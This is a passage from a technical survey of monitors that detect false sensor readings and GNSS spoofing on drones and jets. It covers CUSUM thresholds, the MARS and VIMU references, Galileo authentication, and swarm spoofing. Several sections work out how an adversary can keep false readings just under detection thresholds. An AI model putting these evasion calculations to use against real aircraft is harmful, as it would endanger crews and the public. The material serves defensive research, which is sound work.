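The CUSUM is far better than the chi-square test at finding small, lasting errors, but slower to detect a large jump. Each test needs only a few arithmetic operations per reading, so running both takes little computing power. The CUSUM needs four sums to cover both directions on both axes. To keep their combined false alarms at one per 1,000 hours, the designer has to raise h to about 16.2 standard deviations, and a 3-metre shift then takes 6.6 seconds to detect.

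These thresholds are fragile because they rely on the extreme tail of the bell curve. If the real noise is 20 per cent larger than the designer assumed, the chi-square monitor raises a false alarm about every 6 hours instead of every 1,000, and the single CUSUM raises one about every 13 hours. Real residuals also depend on one another, because a gust or a wrong figure for the aircraft's weight pushes many of them in the same direction. A CUSUM adds up these errors just as it would add up errors caused by an attack. A designer can use the formulas to choose initial thresholds, but has to correct them with recordings from many hours of ordinary flight.

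### How the filter absorbs a false reading

The 6-second figure is also optimistic because it assumes that a 3-metre sensor error keeps the residual shifted by 3 metres. But the filter corrects its estimate towards the false reading, as it does with the drifting barometer, so the residual shrinks.

Suppose the filter moves its estimate by a fifth of each residual, as in the altimeter example, and no other sensor corrects the position. If the sensor's reading suddenly becomes 3 metres too high, the first residual is 3 metres. The filter then moves its estimate 0.6 metres towards the false reading, so the next residual is 2.4 metres, followed by 1.92, 1.54 and 1.23. After two seconds it is about 0.3 metres. Only the first four residuals exceed the allowance of 1.5 metres, and together they raise the sum by less than 3 metres, against a threshold of 45. Unless noise pushes the sum over the threshold,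 the CUSUM never raises an alarm, and the position estimate ends up 3 metres too high while the residuals look normal.

The same effect appears in the equations of Murguia and Ruths. False readings affect the residual both directly and through the estimation error that earlier false readings have built up. These two contributions have opposite signs, and for a constant false offset in a position that nothing else corrects, they eventually cancel.

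Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy because the alarm would have to fire during the first second or so, when the error is hard to tell from noise. Giving the sensor less weight in the filter makes the residual shrink more slowly, but it also makes the estimate less accurate in normal flight. The monitor needs a second prediction that the suspect sensor cannot influence.

### How large an error can escape

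A short calculation shows how much a CUSUM can miss. Because the sum never falls below zero, each step leaves S(k) at or above S(k−1) + r(k) − b. Adding up n steps from zero gives

S(n) ≥ r(1) + r(2) + … + r(n) − n·b

If there has been no alarm, S(n) is at most h, so the residuals in that direction add up to at most h + n·b. The filter in the example moves its position estimate by a fifth of each residual. In one minute, which is 300 tests, an adversary could shift the estimate by at most 0.2 × (45 + 300 × 1.5) = 99 metres without an alarm. With the chi-square test alone, each residual could be as large as 17.3 metres, and the limit would be about 1,040 metres. The CUSUM lowers the one-minute limit by a factor of ten, but the limit still grows by 90 metres every further minute.

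Only an exceptionally well-informed adversary can reach the limit. Murguia and Ruths assume one who knows the aircraft model, the filter and the detector, controls all the sensors, and sees the true readings in real time. This adversary can subtract the natural noise and replace it with a residual of exactly the permitted size. To use up the whole threshold at the start, the adversary must also know the current value of the sum, which depends on the entire history of the flight and which the aircraft does not transmit. Murguia and Ruths consider this a security advantage of the CUSUM. An adversary who simply adds a constant offset and leaves the noise in place can introduce less error without being detected. In the table, even a residual shift equal to the allowance triggers the alarm after about 51 seconds, because the noise eventually carries the sum over the threshold. A shift of half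 that size would go undetected for about 80 minutes on average.

The CUSUM that Murguia and Ruths analyse sums the squared distance z instead of the residual. This covers every direction with one sum, but z is always positive and averages 2 for a two-axis sensor, so b has to be larger than 2. The permitted residual is then at least 4.2 metres (3 × √2), compared with 1.5 metres for the version that keeps the sign. They show that, in general, the chi-square test permits a long-run error √(α ÷ b) times as large as the CUSUM does. With b close to 2, this factor is 2.1 at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per test and 4.1 at one false alarm in 1,000 hours. In their simulation of a chemical reactor, where they set b at twice the minimum, the factor was 1.28.

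Their proof also requires that errors in the process die out by themselves, as a temperature disturbance does in a stable reactor. An error in an aircraft's position does not die out, so the limit in the example keeps growing.

An adversary who holds the residual at a fixed value also removes its natural scatter, which a monitor can look for. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a check that the residuals still behave like random noise. An adversary who knows about this check can imitate the noise, but must then let the residual vary, which leaves less room for a steady push in one direction.

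### A reference built from rotor speeds

Extra inertial units do not provide an independent reference because, as Tu, Fei and colleagues point out in *Flight Recovery of MAVs with Compromised IMU*, they share the same weaknesses. Small drones use tiny silicon sensors with moving parts that resonate when exposed to certain sounds. Electromagnetic interference can also corrupt the link between the sensors and the flight controller.

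Their alternative uses the fact that a quadcopter has to lean to accelerate sideways. If it accelerates at 1.7 metres per second squared without climbing or sinking, the direction of its thrust shows that it is leaning by about 10 degrees. A computer can therefore work out the drone's attitude from its position and compass heading alone. Tu and colleagues flew a 125-gram quadcopter this way. They also found a way to tell which sensor was wrong. In their simulation, a false position and a false gyroscope reading produced nearly the same flight path, and ordinary residuals showed that something was wrong but not which sensor was at fault. However, the false gyroscope reading could be correct only if the drone's moment of inertia, its resistance to being turned, had suddenly changed. That does not happen in normal flight, so the gyroscope had to be at fault.

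The weakness of the method is speed. A satellite-navigation receiver typically reports its position five to ten times a second, whereas a small drone's attitude controller needs hundreds of updates. Meng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, fill the gap by measuring the speed of each rotor with a tachometer, a small and cheap sensor that counts revolutions. Their system works in four steps:

1. It calculates each rotor's thrust, which is roughly proportional to the square of its speed, and adds up the forces and turning effects of all four rotors.
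2. A model of the drone predicts how these forces should change its attitude and rotation.
3. An extended Kalman filter, a version of the filter for curved relationships, corrects the prediction with position, velocity and heading but never uses the IMU.
4. A CUSUM compares the IMU's readings with this estimate. Each time the sum crosses its threshold, the monitor records an anomaly, and it declares an attack when anomalies make up more than 0.5 per cent of a sliding window.

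The researchers compared MARS in simulation with a chi-square test and a standard CUSUM, both of which used the drone's standard estimate, which includes the IMU. For an attack that adds an oscillating error like the one sound causes, the chi-square test detected 79.2 per cent, the standard CUSUM 93.7 per cent and MARS 99.8 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The first improvement comes from the way the CUSUM accumulates deviations over time. The second, which reduced the undetected share from 6.3 to 0.2 per cent, comes mainly from the independent reference.

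The effect on response times was larger still. The last column comes from real flights, with ten attacks of each type.

| Effect on the IMU's readings | Chi-square, simulated | Standard CUSUM, simulated | MARS, simulated | MARS, real flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | 1.512 s | 0.634 s | 0.024 s | 0.030 s |
| Oscillation with one half removed | 0.323 s | 0.176 s | 0.039 s | 0.065 s |
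| Oscillation with one half reversed | 0.060 s | 0.079 s | 0.024 s | 0.026 s |
| Readings stuck at the sensor's limit | 0.024 s | 0.024 s | 0.020 s | 0.024 s |

When the readings are stuck at the limit, the error is so large that any test detects it at once. The independent reference helps most with the plain oscillation, which the standard chi-square test took 1.5 seconds to detect. In further simulations with weaker or slowly growing oscillations, the standard detectors performed markedly worse, while the performance of MARS dropped much less.

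Meng and colleagues count detections and false alarms for each reading, so a detection rate of 0.792 means that the alarm was off for about a fifth of the time under attack, not that a fifth of the attacks escaped. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would keep the alarm on for 36 seconds of every hour of normal flight, far too much for a system that interrupts the mission whenever the alarm goes off. The test data contain at most about 13 minutes of flight without an attack, too little to show whether a stricter threshold would achieve one false alarm in 1,000 hours.

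### Flying on the reference

The estimate based on rotor speed can replace the IMU's readings as well as reveal when they are false. When MARS raises an alarm, the flight controller stops using the IMU and brakes the drone to a hover, because the formulas for thrust and torque are accurate only near a hover. It then continues the mission using the rotor-speed estimate until the attack ends.

Meng and colleagues ran 160 simulated hovering trials, ten for each combination of four attacks and four recovery methods. MARS kept the drone in the air against all four attacks. The other three methods lost the drone after an average of 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, depending on the method and the attack. They were a low-pass filter, which removes rapid fluctuations, a neural network trained to clean the readings, and the position-and-heading method of Tu and colleagues. The comparison puts the position-and-heading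 method at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it received positions at the satellite receiver's rate of 20 a second, whereas Tu and colleagues had used an indoor camera system that supplied 50.

In a simulated flight along a 10-metre line, the drone finished its mission under every attack but took about 28 seconds instead of 23. Its sideways error grew from 0.26 metres to between 0.36 and 0.64 metres.

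For the real flights, the researchers used a quadcopter with a half-metre frame and four tachometers, and inserted the false IMU readings in its software. It survived all four tests: hovering, visiting waypoints, following a square, and hovering in front of a wind blower. While hovering under attack, it strayed at most 0.27 metres from its position, or 0.47 metres with the blower on. Without an attack or the blower, it strayed at most 0.05 metres. The monitor and estimator together needed about a quarter of a millisecond per cycle and 12 kilobytes of memory, so computing power is no obstacle.

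Two conditions made these flights easier than operational ones. An indoor camera system supplied the position and heading far more accurately than a satellite receiver would have, and the false readings existed only in software, so nothing disturbed the tachometers. Meng and colleagues state that sound and electromagnetic interference cannot compromise tachometers, but those on the test drone sent their data to the flight controller over a wired bus, the kind of link that electromagnetic interference targets. The experiments show that the method works when the reference is uncorrupted, but they did not test whether a physical attack would corrupt it. An adversary who also spoofed the satellite signal would corrupt the position data that the reference relies on.

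### Holding back suspect readings

*VIMU* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds a reference without any new sensors. Its model calculates thrust from the autopilot's motor commands, correcting for the battery's voltage and the time a rotor needs to change speed. A model driven only by commands slowly drifts from the aircraft's true motion, so VIMU also corrects it with IMU readings, but holds each reading in a buffer for half a second first. If the monitor raises an alarm in that time, the system discards the buffered readings before they can affect the reference.

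The buffer protects the reference only if detection takes less than half a second. Small gyroscope errors are hard to detect that fast, partly because many drone monitors use a form of CUSUM that adds up the size of the residual and ignores its sign. Vibration makes gyroscopes noisy, and without the sign this noise doesn't cancel out. If the noise follows a bell curve, the average size of a residual is 0.80 standard deviations even without an error, so the allowance b has to be larger than that. A constant error of half a standard deviation raises the average only to 0.90. Wang and colleagues found that an error small enough to stay within the allowance could still crash their simulated drone.

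Their detector therefore runs a second test next to the CUSUM, an exponential moving average of the signed residual:

M(k) = λ·r(k) + (1 − λ)·M(k−1)

Positive and negative noise largely cancel in this average, while a constant error remains. With λ at 0.01, for instance, independent noise shrinks to 7 per cent of its original size. A smaller λ suppresses more noise but makes the detector slower to respond. The detector also caps each residual before averaging it, so one wild reading cannot dominate the result.

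In simulation, with 50 flights for each test case, every detector found all the large gyroscope errors. VIMU also found most of the smallest ones, which the CUSUM often missed. At the largest errors that the researchers considered possible for their drone's gyroscopes, VIMU raised the alarm within one sampling interval of 4 milliseconds. The difference was clearest on a real quadcopter, where VIMU detected a false reading on all three gyroscopes in about 20 milliseconds, while the same system with a plain CUSUM failed to detect it within the one-second limit. VIMU raised no false alarms when the quadcopter flew the same mission without an attack, but one mission is too little data to estimate the rate per flight hour reliably.

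After rejecting all three gyroscopes, the drone kept its attitude for about 26 seconds on the reference alone. In a flight with the recovery switched off, it crashed at once. In simulation, many flights under the same kind of attack reached the test's 300-second limit, whereas an earlier system with a simpler, linear model lasted less than 3 seconds. The buffer lengthened the average recovery by 66 to 746 per cent, depending on how long detection took.

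The gap between 300 seconds in simulation and 26 in the air shows how much the model matters. A simulated drone behaves almost exactly as its equations predict, but a real one is affected by uneven propellers, falling battery voltage and wind. To fit the model to their 2.6-kilogram quadcopter, Wang and colleagues swung the airframe like a pendulum to find its moments of inertia, measured thrust on a test stand and estimated the remaining values from flight records. They also assume that the motors work properly. If a propeller broke, the reference would be wrong and the monitor could reject a healthy gyroscope. The monitor added more computing load than MARS did, raising processor use from about 51 to 68 per cent.

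### Detecting a slow drift

MARS and VIMU react to errors that would crash a drone within seconds. A patient attacker can instead start with a tiny error and let it grow slowly, as in the example of the drifting barometer. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* tests a monitor for this case on a simulated quadcopter. The monitor predicts the quadcopter's state one step ahead from the current state estimate and the motor commands. It then averages the distance between each prediction and the next state estimate over a short window, and raises an alarm when this average exceeds its normal mean by more than 2.5 standard deviations.

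As the drone followed a square path, the researchers slowly increased an error in its accelerometers and gyroscopes. The monitor raised an alarm after about 12 seconds. A conventional residual detector took about 40 seconds, by which time the drone was visibly off course. When the researchers instead introduced small, irregular delays in the control loop, the monitor raised an alarm after about 8 seconds.

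The time left to respond after an alarm is more useful to a designer than the time taken to detect the attack. Averaged over hovering, slow flight and waypoint missions, the alarm came before the flight path became visibly unstable by 6.8 seconds under the sensor drift and 5.1 seconds under the timing delays. When the alarm for sensor drift came, the median position error was still below 0.12 metres. About six seconds is enough for software to switch to a safer mode, but hardly enough for an operator to diagnose the problem.

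The monitor works because its prediction includes the motion that the motor commands should produce, which the false sensor cannot alter directly. However, the prediction is not fully independent of the suspect sensors, because each one starts from an estimate that they helped to form. The monitor therefore detects only the disagreement that arises within one step. An adversary could stop increasing the error just before the average reached the threshold, and the position would continue to drift. The monitor raised no false alarms in 20 normal runs, but its threshold of 2.5 standard deviations is not high. If the average were normally distributed, it would exceed the threshold for about 22 seconds of every flight hour.

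### What changes on a jet

Large military aircraft usually carry ring-laser or fibre-optic gyroscopes, which measure rotation by comparing beams of light that travel in opposite directions. Sound that disrupts a drone's silicon gyroscope by making it resonate would not have the same effect on them. They also have much less noise and drift, so a monitor can use thresholds closer to zero. These advantages don't stop an adversary from altering the readings on the data bus after they leave the sensor, so checking them against the physics of flight is as necessary as on a drone.

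An error in the model of the aircraft can look like a sensor fault. In a turn, the acceleration that a pilot would feel equals the wings' lift divided by the aircraft's mass, and the lift depends on air density, airspeed and the angle at which the wings meet the air. If a fighter is 10 per cent lighter than its monitor assumes, the accelerometers will correctly measure about 5.6 g in a turn that the model predicts at 5 g. The wrong mass accounts for the entire 0.6 g residual, which is far larger than the noise of a good accelerometer. The designer must either raise the alarm threshold in hard turns, which lets an adversary insert larger false readings undetected at the worst moment, or keep the mass up to date as the aircraft burns fuel and releases weapons. The method of Tu and colleagues treats an apparent change in the vehicle's physical properties as evidence of a false sensor, so it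 would also have to allow for these real changes.

The quadcopter models would not work on a fixed-wing aircraft. Wang and colleagues leave out the turning effect of the air on the airframe because their drone flies slowly, but on a jet, airflow over the control surfaces turns the aircraft. The accuracy of MARS depends on staying near a hover, and its recovery begins by stopping in mid-air, although Meng and colleagues describe it as universally applicable to uncrewed aircraft. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay up, so it would need a different steady condition in which to recover, as well as a reference that remains accurate across its whole range of speeds and angles.

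An independent reference is also possible on a jet, where position sensors on the control surfaces and measurements of engine speed can replace the tachometers. A monitor can combine these readings with airspeed and the angle of the oncoming air to calculate how the aircraft should be rotating and accelerating, without using the inertial unit. The reference needs its own wiring as well as its own sensors, since an adversary on a shared data bus could alter both sets of readings.

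Longer flying hours also require a lower false-alarm rate. A hundred aircraft that each fly 300 hours a year accumulate 30,000 hours, so a monitor with one false alarm per 1,000 hours would interrupt 30 flights a year without cause. A drone can respond to a doubtful alarm by hovering for a few seconds, with little disruption to its flight. A jet in formation or close to the ground has no response that is as harmless, so its monitor needs stronger evidence before it rejects a sensor and has less time to collect it.

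## Checking satellite navigation

Several of the checks on motion sensors need a true position from outside the aircraft, which satellite navigation usually supplies. A receiver calculates its position from the time that radio signals take to reach it. Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the time of sending, and the receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light. The result is a pseudorange, a distance that still contains the error of the receiver's clock. One microsecond of clock error changes every pseudorange by 300 metres. For satellite i,

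ρᵢ = |P − Sᵢ| + b + εᵢ

where P is the receiver's position, Sᵢ the satellite's position, b the clock error expressed as a distance, and εᵢ noise. The three coordinates of P and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, set out the usual solution. (GNSS, for global navigation satellite system, is the general name for GPS and its counterparts.) The receiver starts from a guess, calculates the pseudoranges it would measure there, and shifts the guess to reduce the differences until it stops moving. The calculation works equally well with forged signals, so the aircraft needs separate checks on them.

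### Interference in service

The best statistics come from airliners. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), by the airlines' trade association IATA, uses data that aircraft record automatically. GPS signal losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, many receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover after interference. Careen reports in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, a presentation for IATA in late 2026, that signal-loss events have increased by 60 per cent since 2023.

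Reports of jamming and spoofing have risen faster than recorded signal loss. Creamer Media (2026) cites another IATA database, in which jamming incidents rose by 67 per cent and spoofing incidents by 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The recorded rate of signal loss rose by 43 per cent over the same period. Airlines may have become more willing to report incidents, but counts of signal loss also leave out much of the spoofing, because a spoofed receiver still has a signal. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing* (2024) counts 41,000 spoofed flights between 15 July and 15 August 2024.

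Much of the interference occurs near conflicts. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, cites reports of suspected spoofing on more than 700 flights in Gulf air corridors by March 2026. In the Baltic, BNN's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026) reported in June that there were still hundreds of disruptions in Latvian airspace. Jeppesen (2026) describes an earlier Baltic case, in which Finnair suspended flights from Helsinki to Tartu for a month in 2024 after two aircraft had to turn back. Every available approach to Tartu depended on satellite navigation.

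Both sides in Ukraine use interference as a weapon. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* cites an Institute for the Study of War analysis of a two-month period earlier in the war. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports Ukrainian data on GMLRS, a guided rocket that combines satellite and inertial navigation. The share of rockets that hit their targets fell from nearly 70 per cent in 2022 to around 30 per cent in 2023–2024, and often to about 8 per cent in 2025. Interference explains only part of the fall, because Russian air defence crews also learned to shoot the rockets down.

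*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) found that better Russian receivers have forced a shift from jamming towards spoofing. Drones that are controlled through a fibre-optic cable or steer by computer vision now avoid much of the interference.

These rates do not apply directly to large military aircraft, which usually have better protected receivers than airliners or expendable drones. The recovery times still matter, because a monitor that can work without satellite navigation for only five minutes would be inadequate on many of the affected flights.

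### Power and signal shape

A satellite signal is weaker on arrival than the receiver's background noise. The receiver finds it by sliding a stored copy of the satellite's code along the incoming signal until the two match. The strength of the match, plotted against the copy's delay, forms a single, symmetrical peak.

Jamming raises the total power at the antenna and weakens the match for all satellites at once, which a receiver can detect in a second or less. Spoofing is harder to detect at this stage. The false signal usually has to be somewhat stronger than the real one, and while the two overlap, their peaks merge into a lopsided or double peak. Once the false signal has drawn the receiver away from the real one, the peak may look normal again, so a monitor that starts late or loses its data during a burst of jamming can miss the distortion. Reflections from buildings or the aircraft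 also distort the peak, so a strict limit causes false alarms. The checks add no weight because they use measurements the receiver already makes, but the receiver's manufacturer must provide access to them.

A University of Texas team demonstrated the danger of false GPS signals in June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. A false signal from half a mile away indicated that a small drone was rising straight up, so the drone flew downwards (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, *Drone Hack*). Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*, written by members of the team, gives the distance as about half a kilometre and the drone's price as $80,000. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) later analysed the theory and practice of capturing a drone this way in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*.

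A GPS spoofing test showed that an adversary can take over a drone through its civil GPS receiver. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) adds that the drone was unprotected and the conditions were ideal. Comparing the GPS altitude with air pressure would have exposed the spoofing, because the GPS altitude was rising while the drone descended.

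### Direction of arrival

Genuine signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, whereas a single transmitter sends all its forged signals from one place. Two antennas are enough to detect the difference. The main civil GPS signal has a wavelength of 19 centimetres. If the antennas are 10 centimetres apart, a signal from straight overhead reaches both at the same moment, while one arriving along the line between them reaches the second about half a wavelength later. The delay for a genuine signal therefore depends on its satellite's direction. If every signal has the same delay, they almost certainly come from one transmitter.

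A larger array can suppress interference such as jamming as well as detect it. It combines the signals from its antennas so that those arriving from a chosen direction cancel out. An array of seven antennas can cancel signals from up to six directions, but it also loses any satellites in those directions.

The check fails if an attacker's signals arrive from the same directions as the real satellite signals. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, review several methods of this kind and point out that most assume a single spoofing transmitter. An attacker with a separate transmitter for each satellite could defeat those methods. This attack is difficult because the transmitters must stay synchronised and in the right directions as the aircraft moves.

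The direction test works within seconds, and its main drawback is the hardware it needs. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) rates interference-cancelling arrays as unsuitable for small drones because of their size, weight and power consumption. A fighter or a large surveillance drone can carry one, so the test works better on large aircraft than on the drones used in most published experiments.

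### Authentication

GPS satellites encrypt their military signals, so an adversary without the secret key cannot generate the next stretch of code. Civil GPS signals lack this protection. According to Aviation Week, even the newest civil signal is almost as vulnerable to spoofing and jamming as the original, and GPS is falling behind Europe's Galileo and China's BeiDou.

Galileo's authentication service, in operation since July 2025, protects a signal that anyone can receive. The satellite attaches a tag to its navigation message, calculated with a key that it broadcasts about 30 seconds later. The receiver then uses the key to recalculate the tag and compares the two. A one-way mathematical function links each key to the one before, so the receiver can confirm that the key is genuine. A forger cannot use the key once it is broadcast, because a receiver with a roughly correct clock rejects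 any tag that arrives after its key. The check needs only software, but a jet at 250 metres per second flies 7.5 kilometres while it waits for the key.

The tag proves who wrote the message but not when the signal should have arrived, so an adversary can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them without knowing any key. This also threatens encrypted military signals. A receiver that accepts the recording calculates the position of the antenna that made it, and the delay appears as a jump in the clock error b, which a stable onboard clock can expose. Military encryption also requires crews to load the keys and protect them from capture.

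Authentication is also central to the dispute over the RQ-170, an American stealth drone that Iran captured in December 2011. Shepard and colleagues report that the CIA-operated drone had only minor damage to its undercarriage. How it came down has not been established. Iranians claimed to have used spoofing, while American officials at the time spoke of a malfunction. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* states that the loss underscored the fear of spoofing without proving that spoofing had occurred.

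A forged civil signal could not have misled a receiver that accepted only encrypted signals. The Iranian account can therefore be true only if the drone was using civil signals, perhaps after jamming, or accepted rebroadcast encrypted signals. Public evidence confirms neither possibility. A malfunction followed by an automatic landing could also explain why the aircraft was almost intact. The Texas test six months later showed that such a capture is possible in principle, but it used a small civil drone and does not establish that the RQ-170 was captured this way.

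### Consistency among satellites

A receiver that tracks eight satellites has eight pseudoranges for four unknowns. If one of them is 100 metres too long, no single position fits all eight, and the receiver can detect the conflict from the residuals. Engineers call this check receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Five satellites are enough to detect one bad signal, and with six the receiver can usually identify it by leaving out each satellite in turn. RAIM adds no weight and checks every position fix.

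The check was designed to detect faulty satellites. A spoofer that forges the signals of every satellite in use can make all the pseudoranges agree on a false position, and the residuals are then as small as in normal flight. The check remains useful when only some signals are forged, for instance when a receiver combines forged GPS signals with genuine Galileo ones. IATA notes that receivers that use several satellite systems cost more and may not help against interference that covers the whole frequency range.

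### Agreement with inertial navigation

Inertial navigation calculates position from the IMU's readings alone, so a satellite spoofer can influence it only if the filter corrects it with satellite positions. A designer can add a second inertial calculation that starts from a trusted position and receives no satellite corrections afterwards, which keeps the false position out of it.

The weakness of that second calculation is drift. Suppose its uncertainty grows by 0.5 metres per second (one standard deviation), which is close to one nautical mile per hour, a common figure for a good aircraft unit. A monitor that allows three standard deviations then tolerates a satellite error that grows by 1.5 metres per second:

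| Time since the last trusted position | Inertial uncertainty | Error the monitor tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 m | 90 m |
| 10 minutes | 300 m | 900 m |
| 30 minutes | 900 m | 2,700 m |

For a jet flying at 250 metres per second, a sideways velocity error of 1.5 metres per second corresponds to a heading error of a third of a degree. A small drone's silicon sensors drift much faster. A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared causes a position error of 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten, and gyroscope errors add to this.

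A CUSUM helps less here than with the motion sensors, because inertial drift is also a small, persistent error and can have the same direction and speed as the spoofing. Because drift persists, a false alarm may last for many minutes instead of clearing at the next reading. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* shows that the residual can be no larger than the greatest estimation error plus the greatest disturbance of the satellite reading. If the alarm threshold is above that sum, the false position will always pass the check.

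Panda and Guo try to detect when the drift begins. They trained a simulated drone by trial and error to reach a goal while avoiding a moving obstacle. One part of the drone's software, called the critic, continuously estimates how well the rest of the flight will go. A simulated attack, starting at 100 seconds, moved the drone's position estimate towards a false point over 50 time steps. The critic's estimates fell and stayed low.

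Their monitor uses Bayesian change-point detection. At every step, it calculates the probability that the current pattern has lasted one step, two steps and so on. Suppose the designer assumes a 1 per cent chance that the pattern has changed, and each new value fits a changed pattern four times better than the old one. The odds of a change rise from 1:99 to 4:99, 16:99, 64:99 and 256:99, so after four values the probability is 72 per cent. The method can therefore act on several weak signs without waiting for one large residual. The alarm goes off when the most probable duration of the current pattern is short. As printed, this rule would also raise an alarm at the start of every flight, so a designer would have to disable it for the first few steps.

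In 20 test flights, the monitor's accuracy was close to perfect. Signal thresholds and the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, often missed the attack, while a neural network trained on normal flights raised more false alarms. However, the attack was slow only compared with a sudden jump, and it was large enough to ruin the mission. A jet's position could drift by one metre per second for a long time without changing a critic's estimates. An obstacle moving in an unfamiliar way might also lower those estimates, so the alarm is only indirect evidence of spoofing.

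*Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a neural network to the Kalman filter's residuals. The network's F1 score was 0.91 to 0.94, against 0.64 to 0.76 for a CUSUM. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected, and its maximum is 1. Between 8 and 11 per cent of the network's alarms were false, and that share would be far larger in ordinary service, where attacks are rarer than in the test data.

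### A position without satellites

Inertial drift can mask errors in satellite navigation, but an independent position fix limits how large an undetected error can be. If the fix has a standard deviation of 30 metres, a three-sigma comparison reduces the tolerated error after ten minutes from 900 metres to about 90. The satellite receiver's noise of a few metres hardly changes the result.

The tolerance starts to grow again after the fix. After t seconds, the combined uncertainty is √(30² + (0.5t)²) metres. The tolerance is three times this figure, which is 127 metres after one minute and 150 metres after 80 seconds. A designer who wants to limit the undetected error to 150 metres therefore needs a new fix every 80 seconds, unless the fixes are also good enough to correct the inertial unit's speed.

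Four natural references can supply such a fix:

| Reference | How the aircraft finds its position | Where it fails | Weight and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | A radar altimeter measures the rise and fall of the ground, and software finds the same profile on a map | Flat land, open water, great height | Often uses equipment already on board; needs several kilometres of flight; emits radio waves |
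| Images | Software matches the camera's view with stored aerial or satellite images | Cloud, fog, featureless sea, outdated images | Camera and processor; about a second in good conditions |
| Stars | A telescope measures the angles between known stars and the vertical | Cloud above the aircraft, an inaccurate vertical | Stabilised telescope; almost continuous in a clear sky |
| Magnetic field | A magnetometer measures small variations caused by rocks, and software finds them on a map | Poorly mapped regions, great height, interference from the aircraft itself | Light sensor, but demanding calibration; needs a stretch of flight |

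The accuracy of a star fix depends mainly on how accurately the aircraft measures the vertical. An error of one arcsecond, or 1/3,600 of a degree, moves the calculated position by 31 metres, so a fix accurate to 30 metres requires an extremely precise inertial unit. Large aircraft can carry such a unit more easily than small drones can.

A satellite spoofer does not directly affect any of these references, but three of them depend on stored maps or images, which somebody could alter before the flight. An aircraft crossing a cloudy sea also loses two of the best options, images and terrain. If the cloud is low, the aircraft may have only the stars and a weak magnetic signal left.

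### A false shift common to the whole group

Aircraft that fly in a group can check each other's satellite positions. Each one reports its position and measures the distance to its neighbours by radio, so a single spoofed aircraft stands out. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, published in August, show that this check fails if the same false shift affects all of them. If two drones 30 metres apart both report positions 500 metres too far east, the reported positions are still 30 metres apart. In general, when a spoofer adds the same shift c to the positions zᵢ and zⱼ,

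(zᵢ + c) − (zⱼ + c) = zᵢ − zⱼ

so no test that uses only relative positions can detect c, however many drones take part. In simulation, two existing types of detector performed about as well as chance. One of them flagged only 1 attacked run in 60, although its threshold allowed false alarms in 5 per cent of normal runs.

Each drone's inertial sensors can still reveal the shift. When Park and Yoo analysed the Kalman filter's residuals after simulated flights, they detected all 20 attacks at each speed from 2 to 20 centimetres per second, with one false alarm in ten normal flights. These speeds are far below the 1.5 metres per second in the inertial example, probably because simulated sensors have simpler errors than real ones. Even a correct alarm would not give the drones their true positions.

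Park and Yoo address this by equipping some drones with an absolute reference, such as a camera that recognises mapped landmarks. One trusted reference is enough to detect a common shift. Recovering every drone's position requires at least three references that are not in a straight line, because the measured distances determine the group's shape but not its location or orientation, and they fit its mirror image equally well. Software reconstructs the shape, then moves, turns and if necessary flips it to match the references, ignoring any minority of references that disagrees with the rest.

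The researchers tested this with eight simulated drones, four of which had a reference. The attack shifted the positions reported by satellite navigation by about 10.1 metres without setting off any of the autopilots' built-in alarms. The method recovered the true positions with a median error of 0.33 metres for the drones with a reference and 0.39 metres for the others.

An absolute reference can drift too, for example if its map is slightly misaligned. If it drifts at a rate γ in the same direction as the attack, the slowest attack that the monitor can detect moves at

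v = 2γ ÷ (1 − tₛ/T)

where T is the length of the observation and tₛ the time at which the attack begins. Sensor noise raises the limit further. With an attack that began a quarter of the way through, the simulations gave a limit of 2.66γ + 1.3 centimetres per second. A reference that drifts by 1 centimetre per second can therefore hide an attack of almost 4 centimetres per second.

The references also have to fail independently. Recovery worked when a quarter of them were compromised, with an error of 0.31 metres, but the error rose to 2.27 metres when half were compromised. The simulated camera was accurate only within about 4 metres of the area with landmarks, so the experiment provides little evidence about navigation over long distances.

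In practice, an attacker can hardly produce exactly the same shift across the whole group. Real satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, so their signals cross a small group as almost flat waves. Waves from a nearby transmitter are noticeably curved, and the attacker can delay the whole signal but cannot remove the curve. At a drone a distance q from the centre of the group, the curved wave lags a flat one by about q² ÷ 2d, where d is the distance to the transmitter. For q = 45 metres and d = 5 kilometres, the lag is 20 centimetres, compared with 0.05 millimetres for a real satellite.

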